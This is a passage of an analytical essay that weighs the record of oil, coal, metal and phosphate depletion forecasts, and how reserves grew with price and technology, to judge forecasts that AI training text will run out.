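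World oil production fell below the logistic curve in 1973, when the first oil-price shock cut demand, and further below it after 1978. The oil left unburned in the 1970s and 1980s remained available, which delayed the peak. Bentley and colleagues calculate that if the early forecasters had allowed for this, most would have put the peak in conventional oil at around 2005–2010. This supports the forecasters' estimates of the total but not their dates, and they could not have foreseen the price shocks.

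Politicians adopted some of these ideas. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter told Americans that oil and gas were "simply running out" and that world oil production could probably rise for another six or eight years. Deming puts world oil production at 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 and 34 billion in 2018.

Interest faded in the 1980s when oil became cheap again. Two petroleum geologists, Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, revived it in 1998 with "The End of Cheap Oil", an article in *Scientific American*. They had already used industry data to forecast production country by country. If a country was past its peak, they extended its decline. Otherwise, they assumed production would grow until half the country's total oil had been extracted. They distrusted official reserve figures, especially the large increases that members of the oil exporters' group OPEC announced in the 1980s while negotiating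 production quotas based partly on reserves. Campbell and Laherrère concluded that conventional oil production would begin to decline before 2010. In the journal article *Peak oil, 20 years later* (2019), Ugo Bardi, a chemist at the University of Florence, dates the peak they forecast to around 2004–2005.

The geologist Kenneth Deffeyes applied the straight-line version of the logistic formula to world production. In a 2001 book he predicted a peak within the decade, and he later settled on 2005. Bentley and colleagues object that a forecast based on the logistic curve was bound to be inaccurate, because world production had not followed that curve since the 1970s. They add that the date of the peak may not depend much on the curve's exact shape. But Deffeyes's forecast covered all oil, so it was wrong.

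In 2009, UKERC published the most careful assessment, which reviewed more than 500 studies and compared 14 then-current forecasts. Nine of the forecasts put the peak in world oil production before 2030. Sorrell and colleagues concluded that a peak in conventional oil was likely before 2030 and that there was a significant risk of one before 2020. Bentley and colleagues went further in a technical report that UKERC had not formally reviewed. They considered a conventional peak before 2020 probable, and expected a peak before 2030 even with heavy oils and tar sands included.

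UKERC's argument depends less than Hubbert's on the total amount of oil and more on how quickly existing fields decline. The International Energy Agency had found that production from about 800 large fields fell by an average of 5.1% a year after their peak. At that rate a field loses two thirds of its output in 21 years. UKERC's *The Global Oil Depletion Report* estimates that the industry might have to replace more than two thirds of its existing capacity by 2030 to keep production constant. Large undiscovered resources would make little difference to the date of the peak if companies could not develop them quickly. The report's summary also says that the usual methods often underestimate resources and produce overly pessimistic forecasts.

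### Deming's verdict and Bardi's defence

Deming, a geophysicist at the University of Oklahoma, considers Hubbert's theory "effectively falsified" by the rise in American oil production after 2008. He also argues that the theory never had any predictive value. Hubbert had accepted since at least 1941 that a resource could have more than one peak, and if another peak can always follow, a single curve cannot show when the resource will run out.

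Deming is clearly right about the American decline, since production that was supposed to fall towards zero is now at a record high. His more general argument goes too far, because a known total and half a century of production data allow only a limited range of curves. But nobody knew the total, which depended on the techniques the oil industry would invent, as the Illinois example had already shown. The correct date of 1970 is not strong evidence for the theory either, because Hubbert offered two dates and preferred the other one.

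Deming's article is polemical. He describes a day of negative oil prices in 2020 as a symbolic stake in the heart of the theory, and spends several pages on Hubbert's enthusiasm in the 1930s for technocracy, a movement that wanted engineers to run the economy. Neither is evidence of how much oil there was. He also says that US production in 2019 was more than 13 times what Hubbert had thought most likely. The ratio is so large because Hubbert's curve had fallen close to zero by 2019. Production that year was about one and a half times the peak of the formula's curve for 200 billion barrels.

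He calls Hubbert a Malthusian, someone who expects growing populations to outrun their resources. That description fits some of Hubbert's other writing better than the 1956 paper, much of which is about nuclear power. Hubbert estimated that American uranium deposits held several hundred times as much energy as all the country's fossil fuels, and he expected world energy use to grow at least tenfold. He thought oil was finite and gave a date for its peak, but he did not conclude that progress would stop.

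Some of Hubbert's opponents estimated the totals more accurately. Richard Gonzalez, an oil-industry economist, wrote in 1957 that totals of 150 to 200 billion barrels would prove too low, and that even 300 billion might look conservative within 20 years. Another opponent, Vincent McKelvey, devised the classification of reserves and resources. Deming reports that the Carter administration pressured him into resigning as director of the US Geological Survey, and that Hubbert was delighted.

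*Peak Oil, 20 Years Later* (Bardi, 2018) defends peak-oil theory. Bardi concedes that Campbell and Laherrère were too pessimistic, misjudged non-conventional oil, and got the date of the world peak wrong. He still considers the theory a valuable warning and sees nothing in the historical data that justified dismissing it. He thinks economists and governments rejected it because it conflicted with their belief that growth can continue. He also blames the peak-oil movement, some of whose members responded by stockpiling food and guns.

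Bardi's explanation, like Deming's pages on technocracy, is about motives, and a forecast can be wrong even if its critics reject it for bad reasons. His praise for Hubbert's forecast of US production was also badly timed. He called it successful in November 2018, the year production passed its 1970 record.

Oil forecasts have to be tested against actual production. In an earlier post, Bardi (2013) quotes Laherrère as saying that his 2004 and 2013 forecasts barely differed, and takes this as vindication, but it shows only that Laherrère had not changed his mind.

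Economics from the Top Down argues that the world's cumulative oil production is nearing a plateau like the one whale oil reached in the 1880s. But cumulative production levels off only when yearly production is close to zero, and the world was still producing tens of billions of barrels a year. Smil (2020), in *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalyptic Thinking*, criticizes the forecasters more harshly and predicts that people who put models ahead of reality will keep making the same mistake.

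### Does it help to count only conventional oil?

Defenders of peak oil have a better argument than these, which is that conventional oil production stopped growing in about 2005 and that shale and tar sands supplied most of the growth afterwards. James Murray and David King argued along these lines in *Nature* in January 2012, and Resilience's *The fate of new truths* (2012) welcomed their article as a step forward for the idea. The question then is whether the forecasters were right about the kind of oil they had in mind.

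The answer depends on what is counted as oil. Four standard sources put world oil production in 2007 at anything from 72.2 to 85.5 million barrels a day, largely because they included different liquids. Bentley and colleagues define conventional oil as oil that flows naturally, together with the liquids that come up with natural gas. Their non-conventional category contains very heavy oil, tar sands and oil shale, which is rock containing solid organic matter that producers have to heat to make oil. The American shale boom came instead from tight oil, ordinary liquid crude trapped in dense rock, which hardly anyone in 2009 expected to matter. Tight oil does not flow without fracturing, so it is not conventional by their definition, but it is not on their list of non-conventional oils either.

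US production rose by nearly 9 million barrels a day between 2008 and 2025, mostly from tight oil, so totals that exclude tight oil leave out a large part of the world's growth.

It is reasonable to judge a forecast on conventional oil alone if the forecaster set that limit beforehand. Campbell and Laherrère did so for their headline forecast in 1998, and UKERC did so for its main conclusion in 2009. Deffeyes's forecast was for all oil, so limiting it to conventional oil afterwards changes what he predicted.

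Hubbert's American forecast is harder to classify. He discussed improved recovery and gave reasons for thinking it would not change the date of the peak much, which suggests that he meant to predict how much crude oil the country would actually produce. But he counted only oil that companies could extract with the methods of 1956, and listed oil shale and tar sands separately, so one could argue that tight oil falls outside his forecast. By that argument, oil from any new technique would also fall outside it, and the forecast could never fail.

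Hallock, Wu and colleagues (2015) show how to test such forecasts more strictly. They compared 36 simulations of world conventional oil production, each with its own assumptions, with actual output from 2002 to 2012 to see which assumed totals of recoverable oil were still plausible. When they ran the simulations, they had deliberately given a range of peak dates instead of a single one, so later data could be used to rule out some assumptions and keep others.

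Even where it is fair to narrow the forecast to conventional oil, doing so leaves out the fuel shortages that made people worry about peak oil. Drivers do not care whether their petrol came from a conventional field. Campbell and Laherrère's economic warning rested on their expectation that the industry would struggle to expand non-conventional oil quickly enough to fill the gap, and that expectation proved wrong. If conventional oil production did level off in about 2005, they were right about the geology, but the shortage they feared did not follow.

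UKERC's forecast of a peak before 2030 could still prove right. A drop in production would not confirm it unless the cause were clear. War has restricted oil exports from the Middle East in 2026, and EIA expects the restrictions to last at least until the end of the year. A resulting fall in world production would not indicate how much oil is left.

### How a peak differs from an exhaustion date

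Hubbert forecast the year in which oil production would peak. His method counts each barrel once, and the yearly amounts have to add up to the total, so production must start falling while a lot of oil remains. In the logistic version, half of the total is still in the ground at the peak.

The stock of text does not limit the total amount that developers use over the years, because they can reuse the same text. A developer can train one model on 100 trillion tokens one year and another on the same tokens the next. The exhaustion date for text is therefore the year when a single training run would need the whole stock, not the year when cumulative use reaches it.

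A developer that reached the limit in 2028 could use just as much text in 2029 and every year after that, so dataset size would level off instead of falling like Hubbert's curve. Sutskever was describing this kind of ceiling when he spoke of "peak data".

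## Other scarcity forecasts and what counts as a fair base rate

The optimists' first premise is that forecasts of exhaustion mostly fail, whatever the resource. Oil alone cannot establish this, so people usually add British coal, the metals in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), and the bet between the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon. Some of these forecasts were less wrong than their reputation suggests. Other resources did run down, but people seldom include them.

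### Jevons on British coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain could not keep increasing its coal use. Consumption had reached 83.6 million tons in 1861 and was growing by about 3.5% a year. At that rate, it would reach 2,607.5 million tons in 1961, and total consumption over 110 years would be about 100 billion tons. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain had 83 billion tons within 4,000 feet of the surface. The deepest mine at the time was about 2,500 feet deep.

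Jevons predicted that rising costs would slow growth, not that miners would dig up all the coal. He thought people would notice the slowdown within a century and that expensive fuel would end Britain's lead in manufacturing. In the second edition he called the mines "literally inexhaustible", because coal would become expensive long before anyone reached the bottom. He also saw that the amount of coal made little difference to when growth would end. He wrote that 50% more coal would postpone the end by perhaps a generation, but at his own growth rate the delay is only about 12 years.

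Growth slowed to about 2% a year in the 1890s. Output peaked at 287 million tons in 1913 and was below 200 million in 1961, less than a tenth of the extrapolated figure. Resilience's *Jevons’ coal question* (2011) argues that Jevons correctly foresaw the fate of British coal. That is fair about growth, which ended about half a century before 1961. He was also right that other countries would overtake Britain's production.

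His predictions about what would follow were less accurate. He thought nothing could replace coal as a source of power, and he called large-scale coal imports a "commercial impossibility". Oil, gas and foreign coal eventually replaced British coal, and the British economy kept growing. A great deal of coal was still underground when the last deep mine closed in 2015.

### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), written by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, contains both a table of how long known reserves would last and a separate computer model of the world economy. Critics often quote the table as if it were the book's forecast.

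The table starts with the "years left" ratio, reserves divided by annual use, and then allows for growth in use:

lifetime = ln(rs + 1) / r

Here s is the number of years that reserves would last at the current rate of use, and r is the annual growth rate of use. For copper, s was 36 years and r was 4.6%, so reserves would last 21 years, or 48 years if they were five times as large. Counting from 1970, the table implies that gold would run out in 1979, oil in 1990 and copper in 1991. With five times the reserves, gold would run out in 1999, copper in 2018 and oil in 2020.

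The book warns that real availability depends on ore grades, mining technology, prices and substitutes, which the formula leaves out. Resilience's *Revisiting The Limits to Growth* quotes an article in *Foreign Affairs* that accused the book of predicting the end of oil by 1990. The article apparently treated the 20-year lifetime in the table as a forecast. Donella Meadows, who co-wrote the book, complained that people made up ridiculous predictions and attributed them to her and her colleagues.

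The chapter opens its discussion of non-renewable resources with a warning about the near future, quoted from the first annual report of the US Council on Environmental Quality, a government body, published in 1970. The council thought that supplies of platinum, gold, zinc and lead were insufficient to meet demand, even allowing for higher prices, and that silver, tin and uranium might be in short supply by the turn of the century. Those shortages did not occur. The chapter's own warning was that if demand kept growing exponentially, most of the important non-renewable resources would be extremely costly a century later.

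The table was wrong about both copper reserves, which grew, and demand, which grew far more slowly than the assumed 4.6% a year. The U.S. Geological Survey's figures imply that mine production rose by about 2.5% a year between 1970 and 2025. All the copper mined since 1970 comes to less than half of the fivefold reserve that the table shows running out in 2018.

The book's computer model links population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources, and its "standard run" assumes no major change in how people behave. In 1970 the simulated world has enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. As the best deposits run out, industry spends more and more of its capital on extraction, until it can no longer replace worn-out machinery and production collapses. The book puts the end of growth "well before the year 2100" and warns that the exact timing means little. American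 Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* puts the exhaustion of resources in that run around the middle of this century. When the modellers doubled the resources, the simulated economy grew larger and then collapsed from pollution instead.

The standard run in *The Limits to Growth* did not forecast exhaustion by 2000, so it is unfair to count it as a failed forecast. It is not a success either, because *The Limits to Growth* leaves the vertical scales off its graphs, and a forecast that has until 2100 to come true adds almost nothing to the record yet.

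### Peak phosphorus

In 2009, Dana Cordell and colleagues applied Hubbert's method to phosphate rock, the source of the phosphorus in fertiliser. They estimated the total supply as past production plus current reserves, and their curve peaked in about 2033. They also warned that reserves might be gone within 50 to 100 years.

The reserve figure was out of date within two years. In early 2011 the U.S. Geological Survey raised its estimate of world reserves from 16 billion to 65 billion tons. About nine tenths of the increase came from Morocco and Western Sahara, where the estimate rose from 5.7 billion to 50 billion tons because analysts had reassessed existing geological information, not because anyone had found new deposits. Cordell's group repeated the calculation with larger reserves and moved the peak to the second half of the century.

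The original date, 2033, is still seven years away, so strictly speaking the forecast has not failed. But it treated a reserve as if it were the ultimately recoverable resource, and nobody would now defend the date on those grounds.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The most famous evidence against scarcity forecasts is a bet between the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich had argued in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that a growing population would outrun its resources. Simon thought that high prices would lead people to use less, look for new supplies, recycle and invent substitutes, which would bring prices down again. He invited Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and any period longer than a year for the bet.

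Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put a notional $200 on each metal. The bet ran for ten years from 29 September 1980. Simon would pay the difference if the quantities that $1,000 bought in 1980 cost more in 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay if they cost less. The contract would be void if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990. Simon had first proposed a stake of $10,000, according to HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*.

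All five metals became cheaper. The table shows their price changes, from Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), next to the exhaustion dates implied by the Club of Rome table.

| Metal | Implied exhaustion | With five times the reserves | Real price, 1980 to 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tin | 1985 | 2031 | Down more than 60% |
| Copper | 1991 | 2018 | Down about 20% |
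| Tungsten | 1998 | 2042 | Down more than 60% |
| Nickel | 2023 | 2066 | Down slightly |
| Chromium | 2065 | 2124 | Down slightly |

In October 1990 Simon received a cheque from Ehrlich for $576.07. NPR (2014) reports that there was no note with it.

Accounts differ on how far prices fell. Our World in Data states that the $1,000 basket lost $576, a fall of 58%. NPR gives an average of 50%, and HumanProgress gives 36%. The changes for the separate metals fit 36% best. The $576 cheque was probably larger than a 36% fall implies because it was in 1990 dollars. Consumer prices had risen by about 58% over the decade, so a loss of $365 in 1980 dollars comes to roughly $576.

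Ehrlich still expected the metals to become more expensive eventually. In a column by Meadows, he compares Simon to a man who has jumped off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well. Simon offered a second, larger bet, which Ehrlich declined. In 1995, Simon turned down a counter-offer from Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider.

### Running the bet again

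Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, asked who would have won the bet in other periods. They used inflation-adjusted prices for the same five metals from 1900 to 2008 and assumed an equal investment in each metal at the start of every possible ten-year window. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 windows, with an average gain of 12.8%. The window the two men actually used was among the 15 worst for him. He would also have won 59.5% of the 25-year windows.

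These results don't vindicate Ehrlich, though. The 99 windows overlap and contain only about ten separate decades. Winning six out of ten is weak evidence, since a fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses 38% of the time. A single window can also move the average a long way. *Luck or Skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski 2009), a working paper from the year before, used data up to 2007 and found an average gain of 10.5% over 98 windows. If those windows stayed the same, the one added later, 1998 to 2008, must have returned nearly 240%.

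Other researchers have reached different answers by changing the rules:

- Our World in Data scored each metal separately over each calendar decade since 1900, and found that the two men would each have won about half the time.
- Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treated the bet as an investment. They concluded that with a carefully chosen portfolio Ehrlich should have won more often than not.
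- HumanProgress divided prices by hourly wages instead of adjusting them for inflation, and Simon won 54.2% of the windows. Leaving out periods when the United States was at war raised his share to 69.9%.
- Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, used an index of 42 commodities. The index was lower in 2024 than in 1980, although copper and chromium were more expensive.

The wage version is a reasonable measure of how well people can afford metals, but it tests a different claim from the one in the contract, so it does not settle who should have won. A metal can become scarcer relative to other goods and still cost fewer hours of work, because wages have risen much faster than prices in general.

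A ten-year price change is a poor measure of scarcity. Kiel and colleagues list other influences on metal prices, including recessions, political upheaval, speculation and cartels. The price of tin, for example, collapsed in 1985 when an international cartel that had been supporting it ran out of money.

Longer records are much better evidence than the result of the bet, and they favour Simon. Our World in Data finds that real prices of the five metals are mostly not far from their 1900 levels, while annual production of copper has risen 40-fold and of nickel 250-fold. That is hard to reconcile with the world having been close to running out of these metals.

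### Where depletion was real

The 1972 Club of Rome book also listed Atlantic cod among the fish that were becoming scarce. That warning was right. Twenty years later, Canada closed its northern cod fishery off Newfoundland because the stock had collapsed, and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs. The book notes in the same paragraph that the total world catch fell in 1969, for the first time since 1950. That dip meant little, because the catch soon recovered and went on growing.

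Antarctic whalers likewise hunted the largest species until it became rare, then moved on to smaller ones. This went on for more than fifty years, until the industry collapsed in the 1960s and 1970s. *Are two resources really better than one* (Bravo and Tamburino, 2010) models a fleet that stays in business on income from second-choice species and so goes on killing the first choice whenever it finds one. In the simulations, hunting only the largest species spared the others and did less damage to the largest too. The simulations cannot show what real whalers would have done, but they show how substitutes can make depletion worse.

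Norway is one regional example for oil. Its production peaked in 2001 and had fallen by about half by 2013, even though the price of oil more than quadrupled in those years and Norway had some of the best offshore technology in the world. Bravo and Tamburino cite research showing that 17 giant fields had supplied more than 80% of the country's oil, and that smaller fields could not make up for their decline. Production partly recovered after another giant field, Johan Sverdrup, started up in 2019.

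Steven Sorrell of the University of Sussex, in a companion piece to Koonin's *Global Oil Production Predicted to Peak at 2040* (2009), reports a pattern of peak and decline similar to Norway's in 54 of the 65 largest oil-producing regions. Production declines because pressure falls as a field empties and because companies tend to find the big fields first. Published reserves may not show the decline. At the time, British proved reserves had hardly changed since 1988, although production had halved since 1999.

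Mining districts also stop producing. Jevons notes that Britain had begun importing copper, tin and lead ores that it used to mine itself. Cornwall had been the world's leading source of copper in the early nineteenth century. Its last tin mine closed in 1998, with tin still in the ground, because foreign mines could produce it more cheaply. Jevons also reports a forecast that Wigan's cannel coal, a grade prized by gasworks, would last twenty years at most, while ordinary coal would last for generations.

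### What separates these cases from the failures

The most obvious difference is the size of the area each forecast covers. Production can run down in one region but not worldwide, because buyers go elsewhere, and cheap supplies from elsewhere often end what production the region has left. The same resource therefore has opposite base rates depending on whether one counts regional or global forecasts. A forecast that a large oil region would peak and decline would have been right for 54 of 65 regions by 2009, while every forecast that world oil production was about to peak had failed. The regional figure can also change, as the American shale boom showed.

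Something similar applies to grades of a material. Wigan cannel was a small part of the coal supply, and high-grade copper ore is a small part of the copper supply. People can use up the best grade as forecast without running short of the material, if they learn to use the next grade at a bearable cost. Forecasts that a single grade will run out are therefore more likely to be right than forecasts about the whole material, but a correct one is less alarming.

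Unlike minerals, fish and whales can replace what is caught by reproducing, but they are also easier to destroy, because a stock needs enough adults to breed. The optimists were right about mining because high prices for metals such as copper pay for exploration and for processing poorer ore, both of which increase reserves. But when a rare fish becomes more valuable, more boats pursue it unless someone limits the catch. If too few adults survive, the stock may not recover for decades, even after fishing stops.

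### Problems with counting failures

EPRINC's *The Origins of Resource Pessimism and its Consequences* (2020) compares the resource estimates from the 1972 book with updated ones and traces how estimates of oil reserves in the Gulf of Mexico have changed. Such a list can be accurate and still be a poor sample of forecasts, because people don't retell forecasts at random. They tend to retell a dramatic prediction about the whole world when it fails, while few remember an engineer's correct estimate that a mine had twenty years left. If half of all depletion forecasts fail, and people retell the failures four times as often as the successes, then 80% of the forecasts anyone hears about will be failures.

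Reputation adds to the distortion, since Jevons and *The Limits to Growth* appear on lists of failures for claims they did not make. Sorrell thinks the 1972 book's reputation also discouraged later warnings, because environmental groups feared being discredited if another forecast of an imminent peak proved wrong.

Some warnings fail because people act on them. The Club of Rome book predicted that unlimited whaling could end only in the extinction of "both whales and whalers", and recommended a cap on the catch. The International Whaling Commission agreed to a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, and several species have since recovered. Their recovery doesn't show that the whales were never in danger. But excusing a failed forecast this way requires evidence, in each case, that people's response changed the outcome. Parliament, for example, responded to the alarm about coal with a Royal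 Commission, which did nothing to slow the growth of mining.

A forecast can also be wrong about the date and right about the direction:

| Forecast | Date | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Jevons: growth in British coal ends within a century | Right | Right, though not mainly for his reasons |
| US Council on Environmental Quality, quoted in *The Limits to Growth*: tin, silver and uranium may be short by about 2000 | Wrong | No sign of it by then |
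| *The Limits to Growth*: growth ends before 2100 | Not yet due | Open |
| Cordell: phosphate production peaks in about 2033 | Not yet due, but its basis has gone | Open |
| Ehrlich: five metals cost more in 1990 | Wrong | Roughly flat since 1900 |
| *The Limits to Growth*: Atlantic cod is becoming scarce | No date given | Right |

Defenders of failed forecasts often concede the date but maintain that the direction was right, as Ehrlich did. That defense is legitimate if only the direction mattered, but a claim that something will become scarce at some unstated time is very hard to refute and of little use to anyone who has to plan. Optimists make the opposite mistake when they treat a missed date as proof that the stock has no limit.

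Finally, the failures share causes, so they count for less than their number suggests. The five metals in the wager all depended on the same world economy. Kirchner describes how China's industrialisation pushed up commodity prices together in the 2000s, and how war in Ukraine did so again in 2022. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. If n outcomes have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

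n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five metals and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.7. Forecasts made in the 1970s have a similar problem, because most of them extrapolated the rapid growth of the post-war boom just before it ended.

### The base rate that survives

When forecasters have taken the known reserves of a widely traded mineral, extrapolated the growth in its use, and named a year when the world would run short, the year has usually been too early. This claim is narrower than the optimists' first premise, and the record does not support extending it to single regions, single grades or wild animals.

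Even the narrow version deserves moderate confidence, which Laplace's rule of succession can roughly quantify. If n independent forecasts have all failed, and there is no other information, the chance that the next one fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Twenty independent failures would give 95%. If shared causes make those twenty failures equivalent to three independent ones, the chance is 80%.

The forecast for text does not clearly belong to one group. It covers public human writing worldwide, so there is no other region to buy from, and it extrapolates growth in the use of a stock that resembles a reserve. Those features group it with the failed forecasts. But public text is only one grade of training data, as cannel is one grade of coal, and forecasts about a single grade have a better record. Text has little in common with cod, because training on a text does not remove it from the stock.

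Demand for training text has grown faster than demand for any of these other resources. Copper miners have extracted or identified about six times the reserves of 1970, and because demand also grew more slowly, the copper forecast was decades too early. At the rate datasets have been growing, a sixfold increase in the stock of text would delay exhaustion by only two years, and a ten-year delay would take about 6,000 times as much text. If the forecast for text also turns out to be decades too early, it will probably be mainly because dataset growth slowed.

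## How oil and mineral reserves grew with price and technology

Copper is not the only mineral whose reserves have grown while miners were drawing on them. Econlib, an economics reference site, lists these figures in millions of metric tons, from which the last column follows:

| Mineral | Reserves in 1950 | Mined 1950–2000 | Reserves in 2000 | Mined plus remaining, as a multiple of 1950 reserves |
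|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tin | 6 | 11 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Copper | 100 | 339 | 340 | 6.8 |
| Iron ore | 19,000 | 37,583 | 140,000 | 9.3 |
| Lead | 40 | 150 | 64 | 5.4 |
| Zinc | 70 | 266 | 190 | 6.5 |

Reserves grow when people raise their estimates of known deposits, find new deposits, learn to recover a larger share of the material, or start extracting poorer material because the price has risen.

### Four ways for a reserve to grow

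A company estimates the size of an oil field from its first few wells and revises the estimate as it drills more. In 1944 a team of experts put the reserves of the Persian Gulf at 16 billion barrels, with another 5 billion probable. By 1975 the same fields had produced 42 billion barrels and had 74 billion left, a total of more than five times the original estimate. *Sustainable Growth and Valuation of Mineral Reserves* (Adelman, 1994) uses this example to show how far early estimates can fall short.

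Oil reserves have often grown more from old fields than from new discoveries. American companies added 19 billion barrels to reserves between 1966 and 1977, 17 billion of them in fields found before 1966. The distinction is partly arbitrary. Drillers who find a separate pocket of oil next to a known field may record it as a new discovery or as an extension of the old field, depending on their definitions and the order in which they drilled, according to *The Nature and Importance of Reserve Growth* (Thompson, Sorrell and Speirs, 2009), another UKERC technical report.

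The recovery factor is the share of a field's oil that companies can extract, and it averages about 34% worldwide. They can raise it by injecting water or gas to keep up the pressure, steam to thin heavy oil, or carbon dioxide to help the oil flow. A small rise can greatly increase the remaining reserves of an old field. If a field originally held 1 billion barrels and the owner has produced 200 million, a recovery factor of 30% leaves a reserve of 100 million barrels. Raising the recovery factor to 40% doubles that reserve to 200 million.

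Much of the growth in reserves at Kern River, a heavy-oil field in California, came from injecting steam. In 1942, after 43 years of production, its owners thought it had 54 million barrels left. It produced 736 million over the next 44 years and still had 970 million left. Thompson and colleagues calculate that each extra percentage point of recovery worldwide would add some 80 billion barrels, nearly three years of production at the time. They also cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the average recovery rate could reach 50%, though this might take much more than two decades.

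A made-up copper deposit illustrates the fourth source, a lower cut-off grade. Suppose it costs $36 to mine and process a ton of rock, whatever the grade, and the plant recovers 90% of the copper. The table shows the value of the copper recovered from each ton of rock at two copper prices.

| Copper content | Rock (million tons) | Copper in it (thousand tons) | Sales per ton of rock at $5,000 per ton of copper | At $10,000 |
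|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 10 | 120 | $54.00 | $108.00 |
| 0.9% | 20 | 180 | $40.50 | $81.00 |
| 0.6% | 60 | 360 | $27.00 | $54.00 |
| 0.45% | 100 | 450 | $20.25 | $40.50 |
| 0.3% | 300 | 900 | $13.50 | $27.00 |

At $5,000 only the two richest kinds of rock bring in more than $36, so the reserve is 30 million tons of ore containing 300,000 tons of copper. At $10,000 the next two kinds also pay. The reserve jumps to 190 million tons of ore and 1.11 million tons of copper, though nobody has found anything. In general,

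cut-off grade = cost per ton of rock / (price × share of metal recovered)

which is 0.8% at the lower price and 0.4% at the higher one. Cheaper methods have the same effect as a higher price: if the price stayed at $5,000 but the cost per ton of rock fell to $18, the cut-off would also be 0.4%. The average grade of the ore falls from 1% to 0.58% at the same time, so falling grades and rising reserves can be two results of one change. If the price drops back, the poorer rock stops being a reserve.

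### How much of the growth in oil was real?

Thompson and colleagues use "reserve growth" in the oil geologist's narrower sense, to mean a rise in the estimated total that known fields will ever produce. Such growth accounted for 89% of the additions to US proved reserves between 1978 and 1990. In one study of offshore fields in the Gulf of Mexico, the average estimate doubled within six years of discovery and quadrupled within 40.

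Some of this growth comes from reporting rules. Under the strict statistical definition, a proved reserve is the quantity that a field has a 90% chance of exceeding, so estimates should rise over time even without new technology. American rules were even stricter and counted only oil in contact with a well. Laherrère, the peak-oil forecaster, argued that such cautious reporting was the main source of the growth.

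British data allow a better test because they appear to give proved and probable reserves together. That sum is a middle estimate, which a field has an even chance of exceeding, so companies should revise it down about as often as up. But for the largest British fields, the average estimate rose by about 50% over 27 years, and none of the estimates fell. Estimates for smaller fields rose by only 20%, and they fell for many of the smaller fields discovered after 1980. Outside the United States, middle estimates for 186 giant fields rose by 26% between 1981 and 1996.

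Thompson and colleagues conclude from evidence like this that reserve growth is real and "not primarily the result of conservative reporting". They do not estimate what percentage of the growth is real, and the data do not support an estimate. The middle estimates could also be too cautious. The geologist Lawrence Drew joked that oil companies keep three sets of books, with high, middle and low figures, and that all three turn out to be pessimistic.

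In a 2000 forecast, the US Geological Survey assumed that reserves in known fields outside the United States would grow by 612 billion barrels between 1996 and 2025. Critics called this wildly optimistic. By the end of 2003, 27% of the way through the period, 28% of the growth had appeared in the industry's main database, more than twice what new discoveries had added. However, a separate analysis found 465 billion barrels of apparent growth worldwide and attributed only 175 billion to fields growing in the usual way and the rest to new and revised data. Saudi Arabia and Iran supplied more than half of the growth recorded between 2000 and 2007, and nobody outside those countries could audit their figures.

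Forecasts of exhaustion based on 1970 reserves gave too early a date whether companies had understated their oil or later learned to extract more of it. The cause matters for later forecasts, because reserve growth from cautious first estimates ends once the estimates become accurate. Reserve growth in Gulf of Mexico gas fields slowed after 1987, when better seismic surveys let companies measure new fields more accurately from the start.

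### American shale

Geologists found oil in shale long before anyone could produce much of it. They knew by the early 1950s that the Bakken formation in North Dakota contained oil, and companies had been fracturing wells commercially since 1949. But the pores in such dense rock barely connect, so a vertical well drained only the small volume around it and rarely paid for itself.

The solution was to drill down to the oil-bearing layer, turn the drill sideways, and continue through the layer for a kilometre or more. The crew then fractured the rock one section at a time with water and sand, and the sand kept the cracks open. Mitchell Energy, a Texas gas company, spent most of the 1980s and 1990s learning how to fracture shale cheaply. Others combined its method with horizontal drilling in the early 2000s and later used the combination for oil.

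Shale began to reverse the decline in US oil production in 2008, according to The Tribune's *US crude oil production hit record 13.6 mn barrel day in 2025*, more than half a century after the first Bakken discoveries. Crude oil had reached $60 a barrel in mid-2005 and was almost twice that by early 2013, but for years the higher price seemed to produce little extra oil. Econbrowser's *The death of peak oil*, a blog post from April 2013, compares two predictions from 2005. The oil investor Boone Pickens thought the world could never produce more than 84 million barrels a day, while the energy analyst Daniel Yergin expected capacity of 101 million by 2010. Production at the end of 2012 was 89.3 million, but much of the increase was natural gas liquids and biofuels. Crude oil itself had risen by only 1.7 million barrels a day since May 2005. The post concluded that Pickens had been closer to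 the truth, which was fair at the time.

The post was less accurate about shale. Texas was producing almost 2 million barrels a day in 2012, still 1.4 million below its 1970 peak, and the writer had heard nobody suggest that it would ever get close to that peak again. In 2025 the Permian region, which Texas shares with New Mexico, produced 6.6 million barrels a day, nearly twice the Texas record of 1970. The writer's doubt was reasonable because output from each shale well falls very quickly, but companies kept drilling new wells and got better at it.

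Shale oil is not especially cheap to produce. Dallas Fed (2026) surveyed 135 energy firms in and around Texas in March, when oil averaged about $95 a barrel because of the war in the Middle East. Executives at 80 producers gave the price they needed to drill a new well at a profit. The average was $66 a barrel, with regional averages from $62 to $70, according to Rigzone's *Execs Predict What Price WTI Oil Will Hit in Future*.

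Production therefore depends partly on price. In early 2026 EIA expected oil to average $52 a barrel that year, less than producers needed, and predicted that a slowdown in drilling would outweigh recent gains in productivity. Enerdata's *US remained world's largest crude oil producer 2025* reports that after prices rose, EIA forecast an average of $88 and expected production to grow instead. Production had also grown by 3% in 2025, even though the price fell from $77 to $65, because companies were getting more oil from each well.

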